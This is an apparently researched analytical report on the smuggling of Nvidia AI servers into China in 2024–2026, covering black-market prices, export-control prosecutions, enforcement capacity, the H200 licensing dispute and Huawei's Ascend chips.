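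Those low A100 rents are imperfect evidence of smuggling, though. Nvidia could sell the A100 freely in China until October 2022, so some of the rented servers had probably arrived legally. H100s in China are better evidence, because the October 2022 controls covered the chip before it was widely available. In late 2024 CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers claimed enough stock to imply a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS considers these figures patchy and probably unreliable, but sellers were clearly advertising many controlled chips.

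A server with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's next generation, cost a little over $600,000 in China in spring 2025, according to press reports. By July, the B200 systems that Wu and Olcott found were selling for about $420,000 to $490,000. If the machines were comparable, the price had fallen by at least a fifth in a few months. A B200 server then cost only slightly more than an H100 server had in 2024, and it had more than twice the computing power.

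When many smugglers can obtain servers, they compete for buyers, which pushes the price down towards the cost of buying a server abroad and bringing it into China, plus enough profit to make the risk worthwhile. If only a few smugglers can obtain them, buyers outbid each other and the price can rise far above that cost. A low premium therefore suggests that smugglers could supply roughly as many servers as Chinese companies wanted at that price.

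Growing supply explains the low server prices of mid-2025 better than weak demand does. Weak demand would normally reduce both the price and the amount sold, but Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies could also buy the H20 legally until the US restricted it in April 2025. The restriction should have sent more buyers to the black market, but the price of Blackwell servers fell anyway.

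The B300 seems to have entered a similar market. In late 2025, a few months before the crackdown, it cost 43% more in China than in the United States, based on the Financial Times's American prices. The markup on the B200 that summer was close to this.

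## What did the crackdown consist of?

The crackdown consisted of separate prosecutions in several countries and tighter checks by manufacturers. The traders who spoke to Reuters in April mentioned in particular the case against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who had co-founded the server maker Supermicro in 1993 and sat on its board. Federal agents arrested him on 19 March 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that Supermicro's shares fell about 12% in after-hours trading.

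### The Supermicro case

Prosecutors had filed the indictment under seal in Manhattan two days earlier, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment charged Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors called a broker and "fixer". Each faced three counts of conspiracy, one to violate the export control statute, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and two to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

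The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers from Supermicro as if for the company's own use. The release calls the company "Company-1", and press reports have identified it as OBON of Bangkok. The defendants and the executives then gave Supermicro false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

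Company-1 still had to show inspectors the servers it had supposedly kept. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas, or "dummy" servers, where the real ones should have been. Supermicro's own auditors visited one warehouse in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

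The indictment lists the H100, H200 and B200 among the restricted chips, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report. It dates the start of the scheme to about October 2023, almost two years before the first B300 servers shipped. The case is therefore better evidence about a large smuggling channel than about the B300.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the original charges. His plea is strong evidence that some such scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang remains a fugitive.

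Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said it had learned of the indictment that day and was not a defendant. It later dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two men. Prosecutors say the company's compliance staff were among the people deceived, and they allege that a member of its board took part in the deception.

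### Did all $2.5 billion go to China?

News outlets disagree about how much hardware the case involves. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters wrote that the men had helped smuggle "at least $2.5 billion" of technology to China, and Scannell of CNN also wrote that $2.5 billion of servers were diverted. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported orders of about $2.5 billion, of which at least $510 million later went to China.

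UNB's version is closer to the prosecutors' wording. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. It separately alleges that at least $510 million of servers assembled in the United States went to China "between late April 2025 and mid-May 2025 alone". The release gives no total for the servers diverted over the whole period.

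Company-1 probably sent well over $510 million worth of servers to China, because that figure covers only about three weeks. The number of replicas also suggests a higher total. If the defendants needed "thousands" of them to stand in for servers already in China, at least 2,000 real servers were missing. At $300,000 each, roughly the US price of a B200 system in 2025, those would be worth about $600 million. But Company-1 may also have kept some of its purchases or sold them elsewhere, so $2.5 billion, or about 8,300 servers at that price, is an upper limit on what it sent to China from those purchases.

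### Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors published a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, a Chinese citizen, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. It also connects the Supermicro case to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose missing GPUs make up a large part of Epoch AI's list of suspected diversions.

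Prosecutors allege that Shao placed orders through his own companies to hide that the servers were for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao is a fugitive, and Megaspeed is not a defendant.

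Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an article produced with AI tools from the indictment and news reports, gives a more detailed chronology. Supermicro stopped dealing with Megaspeed around late February 2025, pending compliance checks. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass them. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June.

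If the allegation is true, refusing one suspicious customer did little good, because another company could place the order. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia's decision, Liaw allegedly messaged Shao, urging him to order 256 servers quickly because Supermicro was starting to take orders. He may have meant B300 servers, the first of which shipped two months later.

Megaspeed has said that it is conducting an internal inquiry and runs a "legitimate and lawful business". Nvidia's Jensen Huang told lawmakers in early December that his company had not found evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. By then the case had become a political scandal. Jensen Huang had acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025. The new indictment does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing, but she seems to be the person it calls "Owner-1". Attorney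 General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law.

### Other American cases

The prosecutions began before the Supermicro arrests. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges in Florida against two Americans and two Chinese nationals who had allegedly exported GPUs since September 2023. The charges included export control violations, smuggling and money laundering, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*.

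On 8 December prosecutors in Texas announced that they had seized $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful exports. President Trump announced a legal route for exporting Nvidia's H200 chip on the same day that prosecutors announced the seizures.

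Shortly after Liaw's arrest, prosecutors announced a second case that appears to involve Supermicro servers. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English are charged with conspiring to smuggle goods and violate export controls, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026). They allegedly used Thai companies as the buyers on paper. The Daily Signal reports that they tried to order 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips, for about $170 million.

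That order never went through. The attempt began in May 2023 and had ended by February 2024, after Nvidia and Supermicro alerted federal law enforcement. The court papers reproduce a purchase order from December 2023, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The charges came more than two years later, so they had no direct effect on the number of servers reaching China in 2026. The number of prosecutions in a given month is therefore a poor measure of how much smuggling took place that month, although new charges can still frighten people who are smuggling at the time.

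There may be at least one more large case. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) describes an indictment over more than $300 million of diverted Nvidia servers. But the article's summary also refers to the conviction of a Supermicro contractor, so it may mistakenly combine two cases.

### Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia

The clearest evidence about smuggled B300 servers comes from Taiwan, where prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people on 24 August 2026 with illegally exporting them to China (*Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, Associated Press, ABC News, 2026). The defendants included an Nvidia manager and two former Supermicro employees.

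Of the 74 servers that allegedly reached China, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly from Taiwan, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The prosecutors said another 56 servers never left Taiwan. At the April price of 7 million yuan each, the 74 servers would have been worth about 518 million yuan, or $74 million.

The prosecutors also said that company staff were supposed to visit any customer who ordered more than eight high-end servers. The company in Japan, which some of the defendants had set up, handled exactly eight. That may be a coincidence, but the threshold gives smugglers a reason to split up their orders. Other defendants allegedly created fake websites and false information about the buyers to get around the checks.

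Prosecutors called the Nvidia manager, identified only by the surname Chang, the "key figure" who had authorised the release of the GPUs. They asked for the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others. Nvidia promised to help the authorities resolve the allegations quickly. Supermicro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

Singapore's fraud case against three men began in early 2025. Singapore does not generally enforce another country's unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors need an offence under local law, such as lying to a supplier about who will use the goods. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export or tranship high-performance AI chips of American origin, which gave officials a legal basis for stopping a shipment.

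The table lists the main cases with the latest step reported for each.

| Case | Charges announced | Alleged scale or activity | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, three men | Early 2025 | Fraud involving $390 million of servers | Charged |
| Florida, four people | November 2025 | GPU exports from September 2023 to November 2025 | Charged |
| Texas, Hsu and Hao Global | December 2025 | Smuggling; $50 million in technology and cash seized | Guilty pleas |
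| New York, Liaw and others | March 2026, expanded in December | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw awaits trial; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | March 2026 | Attempted order of 750 servers for $170 million | Charged |
| Taiwan, nine people | August 2026 | 74 B300 servers sent to China, 56 stopped | Charged |

### How can one prosecution affect the whole market?

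The servers in the New York case made up a fairly small part of the trade. If only $510 million worth went to China, at $300,000 per server, they held about 13,600 GPUs, or 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If all $2.5 billion worth went there, the share was about 14%. The purchases took place before 2026, so Company-1 may have stopped sending servers to China months before the arrests. Any sudden fall in supply in March would have come mostly from other people's reactions to the arrests.

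Manufacturers had good reason to react, because Supermicro's shares had fallen sharply and the prosecution showed sales staff at other companies that they could go to prison for approving a dubious order. A manufacturer can visit customers' data centres, ask for proof of the end user, or refuse small companies it doesn't know. These measures affect every shell company without a data centre to show, including those investigators have never heard of, but they also delay legitimate buyers. Nvidia later limited what its partners could do, and in November 2026 BIS introduced a licence rule for five countries.

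Some intermediaries can leave the business. A freight company or a legitimate reseller may earn only a small part of its income from servers bound for China, but it risks all of its income if prosecutors or banks become interested. A smuggler who loses a trusted freight company has to find a new one, and strangers may be informants. Caijing's middleman still brought in a server in April, so some small shipments continued after the arrests.

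Smugglers who stay in business charge more to cover the shipments they lose. Suppose a smuggler pays $400,000 for a server and loses all of it if the authorities stop the shipment. To break even over many shipments, the smuggler must sell each server that arrives for $400,000 ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of shipments lost. The break-even price is $421,000 if 5% are lost and $571,000 if 30% are lost. In the Taiwanese case the authorities stopped 56 of 130 servers, or 43%, which gives about $700,000. The normal loss rate is almost certainly lower than 43%, because shipments that nobody detects never appear in court papers.

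By this formula, the smuggler would have to lose 60% of shipments before the break-even price reached $1 million. But smugglers also want compensation for the risk of prison, and each reseller can raise its margin. If three resellers in a row raise theirs from 5% to 15%, the final price rises by 31% even if the first seller charges the same. The formula also leaves out buyers bidding against each other once few sellers remain, which may matter more than the cost of lost shipments. None of these calculations measures how much of the April price was due to enforcement.

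### How much can the enforcers do?

BIS has few resources for the size of the trade. Its annual enforcement budget of about $55 million, the figure CNAS used in 2025, is about 2% of what Company-1 allegedly spent on servers. Its agents, who also investigate illegal exports of many other goods, do much of the detailed work that a prosecution needs. In Houston, for example, a BIS special agent set out the evidence under oath in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), which accused a defendant of conspiring to violate export controls.

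In November 2026 The Atlantic reported that the Commerce Department had moved some BIS agents to the personal security detail of its secretary, Howard Lutnick. The transfers followed the departure of some of his regular guards, according to Raw Story's *Lutnick's 'completely inappropriate' move put chip-smuggling cops on security duty* (2026). International Business Times' *Lutnick Pulled Agents From US AI Chip Security* (2026) reported that the department confirmed making temporary assignments and cited credible threats. Smith's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) noted that the department had also been asking Congress for more enforcement agents.

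The damage to enforcement depends on how many agents moved and for how long. Losing even a few could matter in a small agency, because a smuggling investigation can take years and a new agent has to learn the case from the beginning.

In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials described "chaos" and micromanagement, and alleged that the Commerce Department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. A second CBS report, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, quoted a source who said that cases "died inside Commerce". Investigators there had turned to the FBI instead.

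These accounts are compatible with a real crackdown. The FBI and federal prosecutors can pursue a case even if the Commerce Department's leaders do not want to, and both took part in the New York investigation, which Blanche said in December had been running for more than a year. But the accusations come from insiders, some of whom may have personal reasons to criticise Lutnick, and the public can't examine most of the cases they concern. If the accusations are true, American enforcement in 2026 was weaker than the number of arrests suggests, and smugglers may have overestimated the danger.

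### Checking where the chips are

The replicas in the Supermicro case show that an inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels cannot tell whether a server contains working GPUs. A technical check would query the chips directly.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled chips have a location-verification mechanism before export. It also required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

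One method measures how long a chip takes to reply. A computer in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key built into the hardware, so a replica could not give a valid answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer returns after 5 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometres, and the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A server that replied this quickly to a computer in Bangkok could not be in China.

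A slow reply proves much less, because it may only mean that the network was busy. The method is also less precise near a border, since a chip in Hong Kong and one in Shenzhen would give almost the same result. An owner can also disconnect a server from the internet, so the check works only if someone investigates chips that stop replying.

In late 2025, Nvidia developed software that data centre operators can use to show that their servers are where they should be. Installing it is optional, so a smuggler can decline. But a manufacturer could require it as a condition of sale, and would then learn within days if a customer's servers stopped reporting their location. By contrast, the August audit in the Supermicro case came months after the alleged shipments of spring 2025, and the auditors found a warehouse full of replicas.

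## Why did legal Nvidia chips and Chinese chips not fill the gap?

In April 2026, Chinese companies that could not get smuggled B300 servers could not get enough of the alternatives either. One was Nvidia's older H200, which the United States had agreed to license, but Nvidia had not sold any under the new policy because the US and Chinese governments disagreed over the conditions. The other was Chinese chips, mainly from Huawei, but Chinese chipmakers could not make enough of them.

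The H200 could have replaced the B300 for many purposes. DeepSeek-R1's parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at eight bits each, the lowest precision at which an H200 calculates directly. A server with eight H200s has 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough for one copy of the model. A B300 server has room for up to six copies at four bits per parameter. A company using H200s would therefore need several times as many servers to run the same models.

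### Washington's permission and Beijing's block

In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and that the US government would take 25% of the sales. The government's share became an import tariff, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The US government later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

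Chinese authorities told customs officers to block Nvidia's H200 chips. In late April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had still sold none to China. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). More Chinese companies had received US approval by then (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026), so a lack of US licences was no longer the main obstacle.

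That month the technology publication The Information reported that Beijing planned to let leading AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy a limited number of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first.

The first substantial deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explained that China was issuing import licences case by case. Each shipment therefore now needed approval from both governments. Chinese regulators told the companies they could send the rest of their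 chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each by then. Small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

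On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress did not say why shipments had stopped or whether they would resume, but Beijing's import limits gave customers little reason to order more.

### How many H200s did Chinese companies get?

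If five companies received 10,000 H200s each, the total was roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 was 480,000 H100-equivalents, or 40,000 a month. The approved imports would have replaced about five weeks of smuggling at that rate, and they arrived months after the April price rise.

The stockpile in Hong Kong is far larger. At 600,000 H100-equivalents, it would nearly match Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If Beijing let these chips in, they could greatly reduce the shortage.

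However, the figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI's estimates for H100 servers imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 to $37,500 per GPU. If H200s cost about the same, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 to 96,000 of them, while 600,000 would cost at least $15 billion. Nvidia can't have sold many before that quarter, since Kessler had described exports as minimal in mid-July. Nvidia may record some of the sales under other countries because server makers there bought the chips first. The two sources may have counted chips that customers had ordered but not yet received, or may have been wrong.

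Chinese companies would struggle to use 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* points out that the city cannot power that many. An eight-GPU H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need up to about 750 megawatts before cooling. OBON's servers, by comparison, would have needed a little over 100 megawatts.

Nvidia does not seem to have counted on this business. In August it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter, assuming none from sales of data-centre computing hardware to China. The $2.4 billion it then sold there equalled about 2% of that forecast.

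Chinese companies also turned to a weaker product that US rules allow. In October Reuters reported that the three biggest buyers, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, had ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards. At list prices these would cost more than $35 billion, or about $11,700 each. Cards of this type usually lack the fast direct links between GPUs that large training runs need, so they suit inference better. The size of the orders suggests demand for Nvidia hardware was still very strong, but they might not be filled, and Beijing had already turned against another Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 6000D, in 2025.

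### Why did Beijing refuse chips its companies wanted?

Beijing mainly wants to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington controls. Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 support this concern. A company that builds its data centres around the H200 could lose access to new chips just as suddenly.

The second aim is to help Chinese chipmakers. If ByteDance and Alibaba could buy as many H200s as they liked, they would have less reason to order from Huawei or to fix the problems that appear when engineers use an unfamiliar chip. Guaranteed customers also make it easier for a chipmaker to invest in better designs and for its suppliers to build factories.

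But in the short term, blocking H200 imports leaves Chinese companies with less computing power. It does not lead to more Huawei chips when Chinese chipmakers can already sell everything they produce. Beijing's reported plan to reserve H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference would limit this shortfall, because it allows imports where Chinese chips are weakest.

Chinese officials have some basis for the security concerns they have raised, though these may be partly a bargaining tactic. A chip that reports its location, as the Chip Security Act would require, gives an American company some information about a Chinese data centre. A suspicious buyer could also see the laboratory tests in the United States as a chance to tamper with the H200s.

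Washington's conditions are meant to make the sales less risky for the United States. The tests stop Nvidia from shipping chips faster than the licence allows, and the limits on volume protect American customers and keep China's share down. Supporters of the sales can also argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips keep writing software for them, which makes it harder for Huawei to win customers. Beijing wants those developers to switch, so its block makes sense.

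Washington opponents of the H200 sales object mainly to the quantity. If all ten approved buyers had received 100,000 H200s each, China would have gained a million H100-equivalents, about one and a half times what Epoch AI estimates was smuggled in over two years.

### What can Huawei's Ascend 950 do?

Huawei announced the Ascend 950, part of its Ascend line of AI chips, in September 2025 and planned two versions. The 950PR, due in early 2026, has cheaper, slower memory and is meant for reading users' prompts and for recommendation systems. The 950DT, due at the end of 2026, has faster memory for training models and generating answers. The 950DT could most easily have replaced an H200, but it was not yet due in April.

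Huawei says both versions of the Ascend 950 run at 2 petaFLOPS at FP4, the four-bit precision at which a B300 reaches about 14, so it takes about seven Ascend 950s to match one B300 on that measure. The Ascend 950 is closer to the H200. The 950DT version has about as much memory as the H200, a little over 140 gigabytes, and its memory is only slightly slower, but it has about half the H200's total processing performance (TPP).

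Huawei has moved the planned release of its next-generation Ascend 960DT forward by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian article on Huawei's September conference. Huawei says each Ascend 960 will be about twice as powerful as its predecessor. The memory figures for the 960DT below come from another Russian report, ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the TPP figures for both Ascend chips are calculated from Huawei's claims.

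| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | TPP | First available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | about 8,000 | Planned for late 2026 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 15,832 | 2024 |
| Ascend 960DT | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | about 16,000 | Planned for early 2027 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | about 56,000 | 2025 |

If the 960DT meets these specifications, its memory will be faster than the B300's, which would make it useful for inference. For training, where calculation speed matters more, it would roughly match the H200, which went on sale more than two years earlier. The specifications are Huawei's own figures for a chip it has not yet released, and Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of them still need a data sheet.

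Huawei tries to make up for the weakness of each chip by connecting more of them. At its conference it presented a design that would link up to a million processors. With enough chips and fast enough links, a cluster of Ascends can do the same work as a smaller cluster of B300s. China has plenty of electricity to meet the Ascend cluster's higher power needs, but the many extra chips it requires are scarce.

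### How many can Huawei make?

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon, and some Ascend chips contain two. If Huawei met this target and each die became a complete Ascend 950, the most favourable case, the chips would together have the computing power of about 800,000 H200s. That is more than Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025, but Huawei has to share its output among all of China's internet companies, telecoms operators and government data centres. Huawei admitted at its September 2026 conference that supply could not keep up with demand.

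Manufacturing is the main limit on the supply of Chinese chips. US rules bar Taiwan's TSMC, the world's most advanced chip manufacturer, from making Huawei's Ascend chips, so Huawei depends on Chinese factories, mainly SMIC's. US and allied export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of those factories. SMIC can still make AI chips with older machines, but it has to repeat some steps several times, which takes longer and produces more faulty chips.

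Other Chinese designers could previously use TSMC or Samsung for some products. That became harder in late 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report based on four people familiar with the matter. TSMC suspended some of the designers' advanced orders after new US rules closed a route that had not required individual licences. It steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old and far too coarse for a competitive AI chip. The designers will probably compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity instead.

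Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The obstacle is chips rather than electricity, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best chips do less work per unit of energy.

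### Why is it hard to switch from CUDA to CANN?

A company that can get Huawei's Ascend chips still has to make its software run well on them. Developers have used CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, since 2007. Huawei's equivalent is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks).

Most AI developers write their models in a general framework such as PyTorch, which works with both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. When a model multiplies two tables of numbers, PyTorch calls a small program, or kernel, written for the particular chip. Both companies supply kernels for common operations, so a simple model may need only a few changes to run on an Ascend.

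Leading AI companies rarely use only the common operations. They also write their own kernels to save memory or time. A kernel tuned for an Nvidia GPU doesn't run on an Ascend, so an engineer has to rewrite it for a chip that divides up calculations and moves data through memory differently. A poor rewrite may give correct answers but leave much of the chip idle.

The engineers then have to check the results. Two chips can round numbers slightly differently, and over weeks of training small errors may build up until the model stops improving. The engineers also have to replace and test the software that passes data between thousands of chips. One chip failing or slowing down can hold up the whole run. These problems are much easier to handle in inference, where each copy of the model uses relatively few chips and engineers can quickly compare its answers with those from Nvidia hardware.

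In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Huawei for inference. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). "Substantial" is vague, and the statement covers only inference, but it means the chips can serve customers. DeepSeek has also published its inference code, so other companies can reuse it instead of repeating all the work.

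Huawei wants Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Better software would let companies get more out of the Ascends they already have, but it would also increase competition for new ones because it would not increase the supply.

### Who sells the most AI chips in China?

*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang told the Associated Press Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the export controls. It also described Huawei and other Chinese companies as overtaking Nvidia. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that by the end of September Eric Xu of Huawei was saying Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, though Huawei acknowledged that reliable figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect.

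Both men stood to gain from these numbers. Huang used Nvidia's former share to argue against the controls, and Xu was promoting Huawei's products. Still, Huawei's claim is plausible, because Nvidia had sold almost no AI chips legally in China for much of the year.

Official sales are a poor guide to which chips Chinese companies use. They leave out smuggled servers, which made up roughly a quarter to a third of China's computing power by most of the estimates given earlier, and Nvidia chips rented abroad. They also don't show which chips customers prefer. A company that buys an Ascend because it can't get an H200 adds as much to Huawei's market share as one that prefers the Ascend.

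### Where the 2027 budgets are going

Chinese internet companies had planned to keep spending heavily on Nvidia in 2027, partly through data centres outside China. After Washington restricted that route in November 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving some of the money to Chinese chips, according to Reuters' sources.

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.3 billion) on Nvidia chips next year. It may move as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, and would move most of it if it lost access to Nvidia altogether. Huawei is likely to remain its biggest domestic supplier, and Tencent may also buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba, whose planned overseas spending on Nvidia is higher than Tencent's, intends to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to put more money into chips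 it designs itself, while still buying from Huawei and another Chinese company, Cambricon.

None of the three has settled on an amount. They are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the new rules, and the chips they want may not be available anyway.

Three of the sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall. This suggests that Chinese chips cannot fully replace Nvidia's, since the companies would otherwise probably change suppliers and keep their total spending about the same. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the US rule on 18 November, "It sets everyone back in China." The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

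### Could Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China later?

The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. On a visit to Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump told Fox News that he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in "two or three years", when it would have something better (*Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years*, 2026). By the end of the month he was ruling out Blackwell chips for China (*Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips*, Times of Oman, 2026). The two statements are compatible if he meant that China could not have the chips yet.

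Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China about two years after Nvidia announced it. On the timetable he gave in Shenzhen, the B300 would be three and a half to five years old when sales were allowed. His term ends in January 2029, so the decision may fall to another president. Beijing would also have to allow the imports.

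## What happened to the price after April, and how far can the quotes be trusted?

The price of a B300 server in China more than tripled between April and November 2026. It passed 8 million yuan in June, 12 million by early August and 17 million by 10 October. In mid-November, servers in stock were reportedly selling for more than 22 million yuan, or about $3.3 million. Nearly all of these figures come from traders, and most are asking prices.

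### The price from April to December

In a Financial Times report published on 24 June, several Chinese chip traders said a DGX B300 cost more than 8 million yuan, twice as much as six months earlier, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. That price was at least 14% above the highest April quotes.

By 3 August, sellers wanted more than 12 million yuan for a server in stock, according to people in the trade who spoke to 雷峰网 (Leiphone), a Chinese technology site. They remembered quotes of a little over 4 million just after the Spring Festival in mid-February. If they are right, most of the increase that Reuters reported in April happened in about ten weeks. Sellers changed their prices every week at first, but every day by August.

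Caijing reported quotes above 15 million yuan in September and above 17 million on 10 October. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) gave a figure of $2.8 million early in November, and *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) repeated it two days later. Both articles cover the same Nvidia policy, so the figure probably comes from a single report. One headline calls it a "markup" and the other the price of a "rack", which normally means a cabinet that can hold several servers. The figure fits the other prices best if it is the full price of one server.

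The 22 million yuan figure comes from Leiphone's *黄仁勋归期悬而未决，买GPU的人已经不敢下单* ("With Jensen Huang's return undecided, GPU buyers no longer dare to order"), published on 18 November. Leiphone describes it as a sale price, which makes it more useful than a quote, but the headline suggests few buyers were still placing orders.

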